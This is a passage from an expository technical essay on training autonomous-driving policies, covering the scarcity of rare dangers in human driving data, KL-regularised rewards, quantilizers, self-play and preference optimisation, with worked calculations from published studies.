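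Individual cases are more direct evidence that unexpected braking causes harm. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles the following year. NHTSA had also begun investigating Tesla's driver assistance in February 2022, after 354 complaints of sudden braking, often at motorway speeds and with nothing in the way.

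These cases show that a driving policy's safety depends partly on how it affects the drivers behind, and recorded human driving is good evidence of what those drivers expect. The cases don't support copying unlawful habits, because braking for no reason is bad driving that a car can avoid without breaking a rule. A careful imitator would still come to a full stop at a stop sign, but it would brake early and gently so that a driver behind who expected it to roll through had time to notice.

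### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo made its robotaxis drive more like other people because cars that were too passive were disrupting traffic. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article from late 2025, describes robotaxis that had become noticeably less timid. David Margines, who manages Waymo's product development, told the newspaper that the company had been making them "confidently assertive". Waymo considered the change necessary to run a larger service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

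A passive car can be a hazard as well as a nuisance. At an all-way stop, drivers take turns by watching for small signs of movement. If a car waits when its turn comes, the other drivers must guess whether it will move, and two of them may set off together. A car that doesn't enter a reasonable gap in traffic encourages the drivers behind to swerve around it.

Some of the behaviour people noticed in 2025 was plainly illegal. In September, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. California has since given police a way to send the company notices of such violations. In October, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses.

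Neither case establishes that the new style of driving was to blame, despite the timing. A car may turn illegally because it has misread a sign, and a car that drives timidly everywhere else could make the same mistake. Waymo also trains its system with rewards, so the change was probably a decision about how to balance caution against progress rather than a habit learned from recordings. The company therefore faced the trade-off that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wanted to make transparent, and settled it internally.

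### Telling a convention from a shared fault

A simple test of a driving habit is to imagine that one car drops it as considerately as possible, for instance by braking gently, while other drivers' behaviour and expectations stay the same. If the expected harm rises, the habit is a useful convention that an automated car should generally copy, but if it falls, the habit is a shared fault. The estimate of harm must include people outside the traffic, such as a child on the pavement, who bear some of the risk without sharing in the benefit.

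A self-driving car in the United States should copy the habit of driving on the right, because one car on the left would be a disaster. It should also copy drivers who move off promptly when it is their turn at an all-way stop. It should not copy drivers who squeeze past cyclists, because waiting for a gap protects the cyclist and delays the cars behind by a few seconds. Stopping fully at a stop sign is also better than rolling through, though by a smaller margin, provided the car slows down early enough for the driver behind to see that it is stopping.

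Speeding with the traffic can go either way. Suppose the limit on a dual carriageway is 90 km/h and the cars in the next lane are doing 100, with 15 of them in each kilometre. A car that keeps to the limit will have

$$(100-90)\times 15=150$$

cars overtake it every hour, and some of the drivers behind it will change lanes to get past. Matching their speed avoids all of this but makes the car's braking distance 23% longer. Which effect matters more is a question for crash data, and the answer may differ from road to road. On an empty road, nobody needs to overtake, so the higher speed has a cost and no safety benefit.

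Copying other drivers' speed is much more clearly wrong outside a school, even if every driver on the street is speeding. If the limit is 30 km/h and the traffic is doing 45, a car that keeps up with the traffic needs 2.25 times as much distance to brake as it would at 30. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that slows down gradually to 30 also slows everyone behind it.

The test works less well for a large fleet, because thousands of cars with the same software can change what other people expect. If many of the cars on a road match the speed of surrounding traffic, they are partly copying one another, and nothing in that rule brings the speed back down. If they all keep to the speed limit instead, traffic slows down, which weakens the main safety argument for exceeding the limit.

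## Why ordinary driving data teaches little about rare dangers

Recordings of ordinary driving contain many rolling stops, so a system trained to imitate them learns that habit easily. Because the recordings contain very few emergencies, the system can copy everyday driving almost perfectly without enough examples to learn what to do when a child runs into the road.

### How many crashes a recording contains

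NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates that police reported 6.18 million crashes in the United States that year over 3,294 billion miles of driving, or 1.88 crashes per million miles. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a car recording data could be any of them. The National Safety Council lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, so an average vehicle is in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. Deaths are far rarer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest rate, 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026.

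Waymo's ChauffeurNet learned from the equivalent of 60 days of continuous driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 43,200 miles, and the expected number of police-reported crashes is

$$43{,}200\times\frac{3.3}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.14.$$

Engineers would need about seven recordings of that length to expect one crash, and about 2,300 to expect one death. Counting minor crashes that nobody reports to the police would only raise the expected number of crashes per recording to about 0.3, based on the Council's estimates.

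Companies now have much more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 5.6 million miles. Tesla's customers had driven 1.3 billion miles with FSD by about spring 2024, according to Visconti's *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*. The table applies the national rates to all three distances.

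| Distance | Expected police-reported crashes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 43,200 miles (60 days at 30 mph) | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| 5.6 million miles (Waymo's dataset) | 19 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion miles (Tesla's FSD fleet) | 4,300 | 13 |

These are only rough guides, because city streets and motorways have different crash rates. Waymo's drivers were also trained safety drivers, who probably crash less often than the public.

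The most useful demonstration is a danger that the driver handled well, since a crash usually isn't a good example to copy. Such demonstrations are more common than crashes, but even if there were 100 close calls for every police-reported crash, 60 days of driving would contain only about 14. These would vary in kind, from a skid to another car running a red light, so there might be only one example of each. Choosing more careful drivers makes the shortage worse, because they rarely get into trouble.

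### What an average loss does to rare events

Behaviour cloning reduces the average loss over all the training examples, and a rare event has almost no effect on that average. ChauffeurNet had 30 million examples from its 60 days, or about six per second, so a close call lasting three seconds would supply about 17 of them. Suppose the network has a loss of 0.2 on ordinary examples and 5 on each of those 17, which means that it gave the driver's escape a probability of less than 1%. The close call adds

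$$\frac{17\times5}{30{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.000003$$

to the average. Engineers would get the same benefit from a 0.0014% improvement on ordinary driving as from eliminating the error completely.

A large network can improve on both, so the error need not be permanent. But it will probably be among the last to disappear, and engineers who stop training when average performance levels off may never notice it.

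One response is to train on the average of only the worst outcomes, a measure borrowed from finance called conditional value at risk. The General Motors system described earlier, from Glassner and colleagues, does this. If the setting is 10% and the network processes 100 examples at a time, the software adjusts the weights using only the ten with the highest loss. Long stretches of straight road soon drop out of training because the network already predicts them well. Glassner and colleagues report a significant improvement on rare events, with some decline in performance in common situations.

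The rare events in the highway simulator included bends and overtaking, which are unusual but not dangerous. A high loss shows that the network failed to predict what the driver did, which can also happen when the driver does something foolish or chooses between two equally good options. The method can't help with a danger that never appears in the data.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that when unusual driving is rare in the data, ordinary driving also interferes with learning about it. They demonstrate this with a small artificial network.

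Nine in ten of the network's training examples are ordinary scenes with two equally good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. The recorded driver picks one, as if by tossing a coin. The rest are rare scenes, each with a single correct action. The software processes one example at a time and adjusts the network's weights after each. A given rare scene makes up a share $p$ of all the examples, and a particular weight has to change for the network to get that scene right.

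Each time the rare scene appears, the adjustment pushes this weight in the same direction. The scene appears about $pT$ times in $T$ training steps, so the useful signal grows in proportion to $pT$.

Ordinary scenes move the weight too. Even if the network correctly gives each action a probability of 50%, the recorded driver chose only one of them, and the adjustment favours that one. The next driver may choose the other and push the weight back. These pushes cancel out on average but not exactly, much as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads, and what remains grows with the square root of $T$. If $d$ numbers describe each scene, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push affects the weight in question. The noise is therefore about $\sqrt{T/d}$, and the ratio of signal to noise is

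$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare scene reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the scene makes up one in a million examples. The network needs $1/(1{,}000\times10^{-12})$, or a billion, steps. At ten examples a second, that is about three years of continuous driving, during which the scene comes up 1,000 times. If the scene is ten times rarer, the network needs ten times as many examples of it, or 10,000, and seeing that many takes 100 billion steps, or over 300 years of driving.

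Real driving includes many kinds of rare scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means that more of the total probability belongs to very rare scenes. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of driving made up of scenes the network has not yet learned, the formula becomes

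$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}.$$

With $\beta=2$, the exponent is 4, so halving the unlearned share takes 16 times as much data. With $\beta=1.25$, the exponent is 10, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

The long list of rare scenes would make progress slow even without noise, because the network would still have to encounter each scene at least once, which takes about $1/p$ steps. The exponents would be half as large, so with $\beta=1.25$, halving the unlearned share would take 32 times as much data, which is still far less than with noise.

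### Where the argument is weak

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give every rare scene its own correct answer, chosen independently of the others, so learning one doesn't help with any other. Real dangers have more in common. For example, a child running out from behind a van and a dog running out from behind a hedge both call for hard braking. Suppose there are 1,000 such scenes, each making up one in 100 million examples. If $d$ is 1,000, learning one of them separately takes 10 trillion steps. If the network treats them all as one kind of danger, $p$ is 1,000 times as large and the number of steps falls by a factor of a million, to 10 million. The number of steps therefore depends far more on how much a real network generalises in this way than on the exact value of $d$.

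The amount of noise is also an assumption. In the artificial data, 90% of examples are coin tosses, but a driver following a lane at a steady speed has less to decide. The number of steps the network needs is proportional to the share of ambiguous examples, so it would need one-ninetieth as many if 1% were coin tosses.

The solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct for their network suggests another limit. Some of its units switch on only for one group of rare scenes. Training doesn't adjust a unit's incoming weights while the unit is off, so ordinary scenes stop disturbing those weights once the unit has become this selective. The random pushes therefore matter mainly earlier in training, and the calculation doesn't show how long that period lasts.

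Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze a simpler training method than those in common use. Processing many examples at once makes little difference, because it smooths out the noise without changing the total number of examples needed. But Waymo's models use AdamW, which rescales the adjustment to each weight, and the calculation does not cover that algorithm. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the problem is worse in networks with many layers.

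They support the argument with a claim about language models. According to them, the "Chinchilla law" shows that error falls in proportion to $T^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting errors by a factor of 100 would take $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as much data. The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

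$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The exponent for data is 0.28, so cutting the data term by a factor of 100 takes $100^{1/0.28}$, or about 14 million, times as much text. $10^{20}$ is about seven trillion times larger than that.

An exponent below 0.1 roughly describes how the total loss falls with more data. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, and ten times as much text would reduce it by only 4%. But 1.69 of that total comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, so counting it as error makes progress look much slower than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent also describes an average over all text, so neither exponent shows how fast a car learns about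 rare dangers.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have better support for their more modest conclusion that simply collecting more data brings diminishing returns. They say explicitly that their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning, and they recommend Mobileye's own approach as a way around the problem.

### What happens when driving models get more data

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much Waymo's models improve with scale. They divided 447,000 hours of driving, all by human safety drivers, into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, the model received five seconds of traffic and had to predict how eight road users, including the recording car, would move over the next 11 seconds. They trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million weights.

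The loss fell steadily as the models used more computing power. The study's two best-known exponents describe how to divide that computing power $C$ between a larger model and more data:

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.44}.$$

With ten times the computing power, the best model has about 4.3 times as many weights and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponents behind these figures don't measure how fast errors fall, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28.

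For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a model needs many recordings to learn less common behaviour. This fits the general idea behind Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument but doesn't confirm their formula.

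The models also had fewer failures in closed-loop tests as computing power rose. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenes in which some of the other road users reacted to it. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Among Waymo's models, which differed mainly in scale, those that predicted humans more accurately also drove better. ChauffeurNet's tests had shown that a network can predict humans more accurately and still drive worse, but those tests compared different training methods.

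The results provide much less evidence about rare dangers. The failure count includes both collisions and cases where the car merely drove too slowly or too fast, so it doesn't show how quickly collisions declined. At national crash rates, the whole dataset would contain about 19 crashes, too few for a model to learn much about any one kind. The improvement also began to level off. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the models were approaching a limit set by the natural unpredictability of traffic or whether the dataset was too small and repetitive. They also warn that their experiments cover too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for closed-loop driving.

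*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and colleagues in which both open-loop and closed-loop scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours would then bring the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000, but would require ten times as much additional driving.

### Searching a fleet for unusual driving

A company that can't use all its recordings can select the most useful ones. In 2024, Musk wrote that only about one mile in 10,000 was useful for training FSD, as Visconti reports. On that estimate, about 130,000 of the fleet's 1.3 billion miles were useful. Musk did not explain how Tesla decides which miles are useful.

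Discarding routine driving makes rare scenes a larger share of what remains. In the earlier example, a scene that made up one in 10 million examples needed 100 billion steps. If Tesla could throw away 9,999 of every 10,000 examples without losing any that showed this scene, the scene would make up one in 1,000. By the same formula, training would then take only 1,000 steps, and the fleet would have to record 10 million examples instead of 100 billion. This is the best case, because it assumes every instance of the scene is the same and the software recognises them all. For example, software that looks for hard braking will miss a driver who passed within centimetres of a cyclist without noticing.

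Selecting clips by outcome can also distort what the policy learns. Suppose drivers pass parked vans a million times, and on 100 of those occasions someone steps out and the driver brakes hard. If engineers keep those 100 clips and 100 uneventful ones, half of the clips show hard braking. A policy that plans several seconds ahead may then give hard braking a probability of about 0.5 whenever it approaches a parked van, instead of the true 0.0001. Some extra caution would be welcome, but a car that brakes hard at half the parked vans it passes is likely to be hit from behind. Engineers can correct for this by giving the uneventful clips more weight in training.

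Datasets with extra rare scenes do seem to help. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that collected 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, from 23 kinds of driving scenario. Performance improved steadily with more data, and increasing the share of rare scenarios improved it significantly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the same study as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than adding randomly chosen ones.

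Engineers can also measure which recordings are worth adding. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided ten-second clips into groups, by city in their main experiments. They trained small trial models to estimate how much each group would raise a driving score that combines nine measures, including collisions, lane keeping and comfort. The estimated gain from adding $n$ clips from group $i$ is

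$$a_i\left(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the most the group can ever contribute and $\tau_i$ reflects how slowly its benefit runs out. The software repeatedly adds a clip from whichever group offers the largest gain at that point. For example, suppose Las Vegas clips can add 2 points with $\tau=200$, and Pittsburgh clips can add 4 points with $\tau=1{,}000$. The first Las Vegas clip adds about 0.01 points and the first Pittsburgh clip 0.004, so the software starts with Las Vegas. After about 183 clips, another from Las Vegas adds no more than one from Pittsburgh, and it begins to use both.

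With this method, a model trained on 42% fewer clips matched the score of one trained on all of them. The method needed up to 82% less added data than simpler selection methods to reach a given score. However, it selects whichever clips raise the average score, and within each city it starts with those the current model already handles best. The larger of the two collections held about 90 hours of driving, so it probably contained few real emergencies.

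The traffic around the recording car is another source of unusual driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the recording car. Ten miles of this data were about as useful for training as two or three miles of the recording car's own driving. Other drivers make mistakes that safety drivers avoid, so their movements could supply some of the missing examples of danger, provided the policy doesn't learn to copy the mistakes.

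### Using crashes and simulated scenes

Official records contain far more crashes than any company's recordings. There were 36,297 fatal crashes in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA, while Waymo's 5.6 million miles would be expected to include fewer than one fatal crash. Investigators can reconstruct how the vehicles moved, as they did for the fatal crashes in Chandler that Waymo used to test its system. But a reconstruction doesn't include what the car's cameras would have recorded, so engineers have to simulate that. It also shows what a driver did wrong but not what the right response was.

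Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAlign-VLA*, calculate the right response to danger. Their software uses driving recordings to estimate how soon the car would hit another road user if both carried on as they were. If that time falls below a threshold, the software marks the recorded path as a bad example. It then generates alternative paths along the lane that speed up or slow down at different moments, scores each for safety, progress and comfort, and keeps the best as the good example. During part of the training, half of the examples are ordinary driving. In the other half, the network receives a bad path with an explanation of the danger and must produce the good one.

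The bad examples and a later stage of reinforcement learning together raised the score on NAVSIM, a collection of real driving, by 1.3%, to 89.1 out of 100. The gain is small, perhaps because most of that driving is not dangerous. On DeepAccident, a collection of accident scenes, the system's collision rate was 3.36%. The alternative paths differ only in speed, so they can't teach the network to swerve when it is too late to brake.

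Simulation can create dangers that nobody has recorded. ChauffeurNet's altered paths were an early, simple example. *DriveZero* (2026) uses a much larger collection of simulated scenes, called SimScale, that lie outside the range of the original recordings. With these scenes added, its camera-based network scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. According to *DriveZero*, it was the first end-to-end system to beat them on that test. It also did best in a closed-loop simulator that it had not trained on.

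The half-point lead over humans can't all be due to the simulated scenes, because the network also learned from a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that scored 95.8 using exact information about its surroundings. Simulated scenes can include only the dangers that their designers, or the software that generates them, can produce. No human has driven through these scenes, so someone has to decide what the car should have done. Tian and colleagues used a scoring formula for this, and *DriveZero* used rewards, so both systems learned from a definition of good driving as well as from recordings of it.

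## Removing dangerous errors while staying close to human driving

A policy trained only to imitate human drivers learns the faults most of them share and sees few examples of emergencies. Engineers can address both problems by rewarding safe driving and penalising dangerous driving, but a policy trained only to earn rewards may stop driving like a person, which makes it harder for other road users to predict. It can also learn behaviour that the reward encourages by mistake. A common compromise is to train the policy with rewards while penalising it for departing from human driving. The size of that penalty determines which human faults the training removes.

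### A price for departing from human driving

Take a single decision. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a human driver takes action $a$, $\pi(a)$ its probability under the new policy, and $r(a)$ the reward engineers give it. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from human driving is the *KL divergence*,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two match and grows as the policy favours actions that people rarely take. Training looks for the policy that maximises

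$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from human driving. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

This follows because the objective can be written as $\beta\ln Z-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The new policy is therefore human driving with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

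Suppose 10% of drivers stop fully at a stop sign, 88% roll through slowly and 2% drive through without slowing. Engineers give these actions rewards of 0, −1 and −10.

| Price of departing from human driving | Full stop | Rolling stop | Driving through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, no reward | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| $\beta=4$ | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.002 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.000002 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.86 | 0.14 | below $10^{-18}$ |

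At $\beta=1$, mild pressure cuts the catastrophic error of driving through from 1 in 50 to about 2 in a million, but the car still commits the common fault of rolling three times in four. If the car always takes the most probable action, it rolls every time until $\beta$ falls to about 0.46, and below that it stops every time.

Rolling stops decline only because the engineers counted them as a fault. If they penalise driving through but give rolling a reward of 0, the 2% probability of driving through is split between the other two actions in proportion to their original probabilities, and rolling stops rise to almost 90% however small $\beta$ is. A reward that penalises only collisions can therefore make bad habits slightly more common than before.

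The formula also can't create behaviour that is missing from the human policy, because an action with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. If a cloned policy gives the right emergency swerve a probability of 1 in 10,000, the swerve needs a reward advantage of about $9.2\beta$ to become as likely as all other actions combined. The system also has to try the swerve during training before it can learn of that advantage.

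Adding a reward to the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, as Grislain and colleagues did in IGDrivSim, gives a slightly different result. Apart from a constant, the cloning loss equals the divergence measured the other way round, $D(p\,\|\,\pi)$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,p(a)}{\mu-r(a)},$$

with $\mu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. At $\beta=1$, rolling stops fall to 0.67, a little further than before, but driving through falls only to 0.0019, or about 1 in 500. The cloning loss becomes very large when a policy gives almost no probability to something that drivers do, so training preserves a trace of even their worst actions. The trace matters if the car samples its actions, but not if it always takes the most probable one.

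### Choosing from the better part of human driving

The KL penalty sets no fixed limit on the damage a mistaken reward can do. Suppose drivers mount the pavement to get past a queue once in 10,000 times, and an error in the reward scores this 3 points higher than waiting. At $\beta=0.25$, the policy mounts the pavement 94% of the time.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method that does have a limit, which she called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions that humans take by their estimated score, keeps the top-scoring fraction $q$ of human behaviour, and picks at random from what remains. Since the kept part makes up a share $q$ of the original, rescaling it multiplies each action's probability by $1/q$ at most:

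$$\pi_q(a)\le\frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

If $h(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that an action causes, multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,h(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of human drivers, even if the engineers never measured $h$ and the score is wrong. With $q=0.1$, the car mounts the pavement at most once in 1,000 times. At the stop sign, if the rewards rank the actions correctly, $q=0.98$ removes driving through and $q=0.1$ leaves only full stops.

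The bound limits how much more dangerous the car can be than human drivers, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will be safer. If the score is unrelated to safety, the car is as dangerous as the drivers it samples from. If the score favours risky driving, harm can rise as far as the bound allows. With a human rate of 2 crashes per million miles and $q=0.1$, the bound guarantees only that the car's rate will not exceed 20 per million miles.

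The bound also holds only if the car samples from real human behaviour. A cloned policy that has drifted out of its lane may do harm that no driver ever did, and the bound doesn't cover that. The selection must also apply to a whole drive. If the car instead keeps the best 90% of actions at each of ten decisions a second, the bound grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ with each decision and reaches $(1/0.9)^{10}\approx2.9$ after one second. After a minute it is too large to be useful.

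### Adding a simple safety reward to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo study, combined imitation and reinforcement learning using over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. The reward penalised the policy for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. It had no term for traffic law or for making progress, because the imitation loss was meant to teach ordinary driving. Training made one imitation update for every eight reinforcement-learning updates.

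To find the risky scenes, the team trained a classifier to predict where one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss. All the policies in the table below learned from the riskiest tenth of the scenes. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures in the riskiest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
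|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the riskiest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, which trains in a simulator to match human driving but has no safety reward. Across all scenes, it failed slightly more often, though by no more than the variation between training runs, and it covered about a tenth less distance. The safety reward helped most where human examples were scarce, and gave little or no benefit where ordinary imitation already worked.

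The policy trained with reinforcement learning alone did worst overall. It swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one scene it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind. The combined policy evidently learned things from human data that it could not have learned from a penalty for getting too close to other objects.

The types of failure also changed. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. Imitation clipped other objects 16 times and the combined policy eight times. But seven of the combined policy's failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, which imitation never did in this sample. Simulated road users ran into the car in 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with six of imitation's. These road users repeated their recorded movements, so when the car went more slowly than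 the original one, a driver who would have braked in real life hit it from behind. Some of these collisions would not happen on a real road, so the benefit of the reward may be larger than the table shows.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. In *self-play*, every car in the simulator runs the same policy, so they all improve together. The best-known example is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Its simulator could produce 42 years of experience an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

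The policy never trained on human driving, yet it outperformed the best earlier systems on recorded traffic scenes with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. At 30 miles per hour, that would be about 4.6 million miles, although the simulation leaves out much of what makes real driving dangerous. Because the policy doesn't imitate human drivers, the ceiling claim doesn't apply to it.

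Human judgement still came in through the reward. It had nine separately tuned terms, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They point out that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cars in self-play only have to coordinate with one another. If they all keep left in a country that drives on the right, they are safe among themselves but not around human drivers. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, call this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

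A later attempt to build on Apple's work ran into several such problems. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to eventually deploy one. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. But they exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. They did worse than Apple's policy on two standard tests.

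### Half an hour of human driving

A small amount of human data can steer self-play towards ordinary driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a behaviour-cloning policy on 30 minutes of recordings. They then ran self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a small penalty for departing from the cloned policy, measured as $D(p\,\|\,\pi)$. The reward had no terms for lanes, distances or traffic rules.

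The hardest test put one car among recorded human drivers in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes.

| Training method | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44% | 19% | 14.4% |
| Self-play alone | 67% | 7% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the human penalty | 76% | 9% | 14.7% |

On the 200 training scenes, the policy trained by self-play alone had a collision rate of 4% when every car ran it, but 24% when the other vehicles followed human recordings. The human penalty nearly halved collisions in the unfamiliar scenes, mostly because the cars kept more distance and fitted in with the traffic around them. On the training scenes, it also brought the cars about 60% closer to the paths people had driven.

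The penalised policy collided at least as often as the clone in unfamiliar scenes, so this test doesn't show that adding rewards to imitation made it safer in traffic. However, the clone had fewer chances to collide, because the simulator removed any car that left the road, and nearly a fifth of the clone's cars did.

The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues used a faster simulator and about 63 years of self-play experience. It also added a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. In tests among recorded drivers, a system trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the rate to 0.7%. An imitation system trained on 52 days of driving, then fine-tuned in simulation, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

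Collisions were also less severe with human data. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises steeply, fell from 23% to 2%. The policy trained by self-play alone had more severe collisions partly because it hurried. Reinforcement learning normally makes later rewards count for less, so a policy gains by arriving as early as it can. Self-play alone finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the version with human data, which waited for other cars and left longer gaps.

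More human data made little further difference, with three hours giving a rate of 0.6% and 30 hours giving 0.8%. The human data seems to have taught the system mainly about pace and how drivers give way, while its skill came from practice. Resemblance to human driving is a poor measure of safety, since the imitation system scored highest on it but crashed more than twice as often as the version with half an hour of human data.

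The human penalty had a drawback here too, raising the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. In a set of 200 especially difficult scenes, the versions with human data caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases. All of these tests used recorded or simple rule-based traffic, so they don't show how people would respond to such a car.

### Preferring the safer of two similar paths

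Even a small departure from a human's path can be dangerous if it is in the wrong direction. Suppose a driver stops 2 metres behind a stationary lorry. One planned path ends 3 metres earlier than the driver's, and another ends 3 metres later. Both have a squared error of 9, but the second hits the lorry.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, designed a training method for errors of this kind. Their network chooses from a fixed list of paths, which the researchers made by grouping similar human ones. For each path $a_i$, they calculate a similarity to the recorded human's path, $s_i$, and a safety score from a simulator, $g_i$, both between 0 and 1. The network then learns to give each path a probability proportional to

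$$s_i^{\,w_1}\,g_i^{\,w_2},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the importance of each. With $w_1=1$, this is the earlier formula again, with similarity in place of the human probability, $\ln g_i$ as the reward and $\beta=1/w_2$. A path with a safety score of zero gets no probability, however human it looks.

A second stage trains the network on pairs of paths, using a technique from language models called *direct preference optimisation*. The network proposes several paths for a scene. The software takes the one with the best combined score as the good example and, in one version, the unsafe path closest to the human's as the bad one. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the difference in reward between a good path $w$ and a bad path $l$ is

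$$r(w)-r(l)=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(w)}{p(w)}-\ln\frac{\pi^*(l)}{p(l)}\right].$$

Training increases the quantity on the right, using the first-stage policy in place of $p$. This makes the good path more likely and the bad one less likely. The effect fades once the network clearly separates the two. Using bad examples that look human focuses training on mistakes a clone might make.

The finished system scored 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, the collection of real driving, compared with 88.1 for the best system trained purely by imitation. Lian and colleagues report that the network scored 88.8 before the second stage, so training on preferences between pairs added 1.2 points.

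These preferences came from a simulator's formula. People can also judge alternative paths, but their preferences may concern style more than danger. Shang and colleagues criticize TrajHF for training a planner to match people's preferred driving style without explicitly considering safety.

### What it takes to outscore a human

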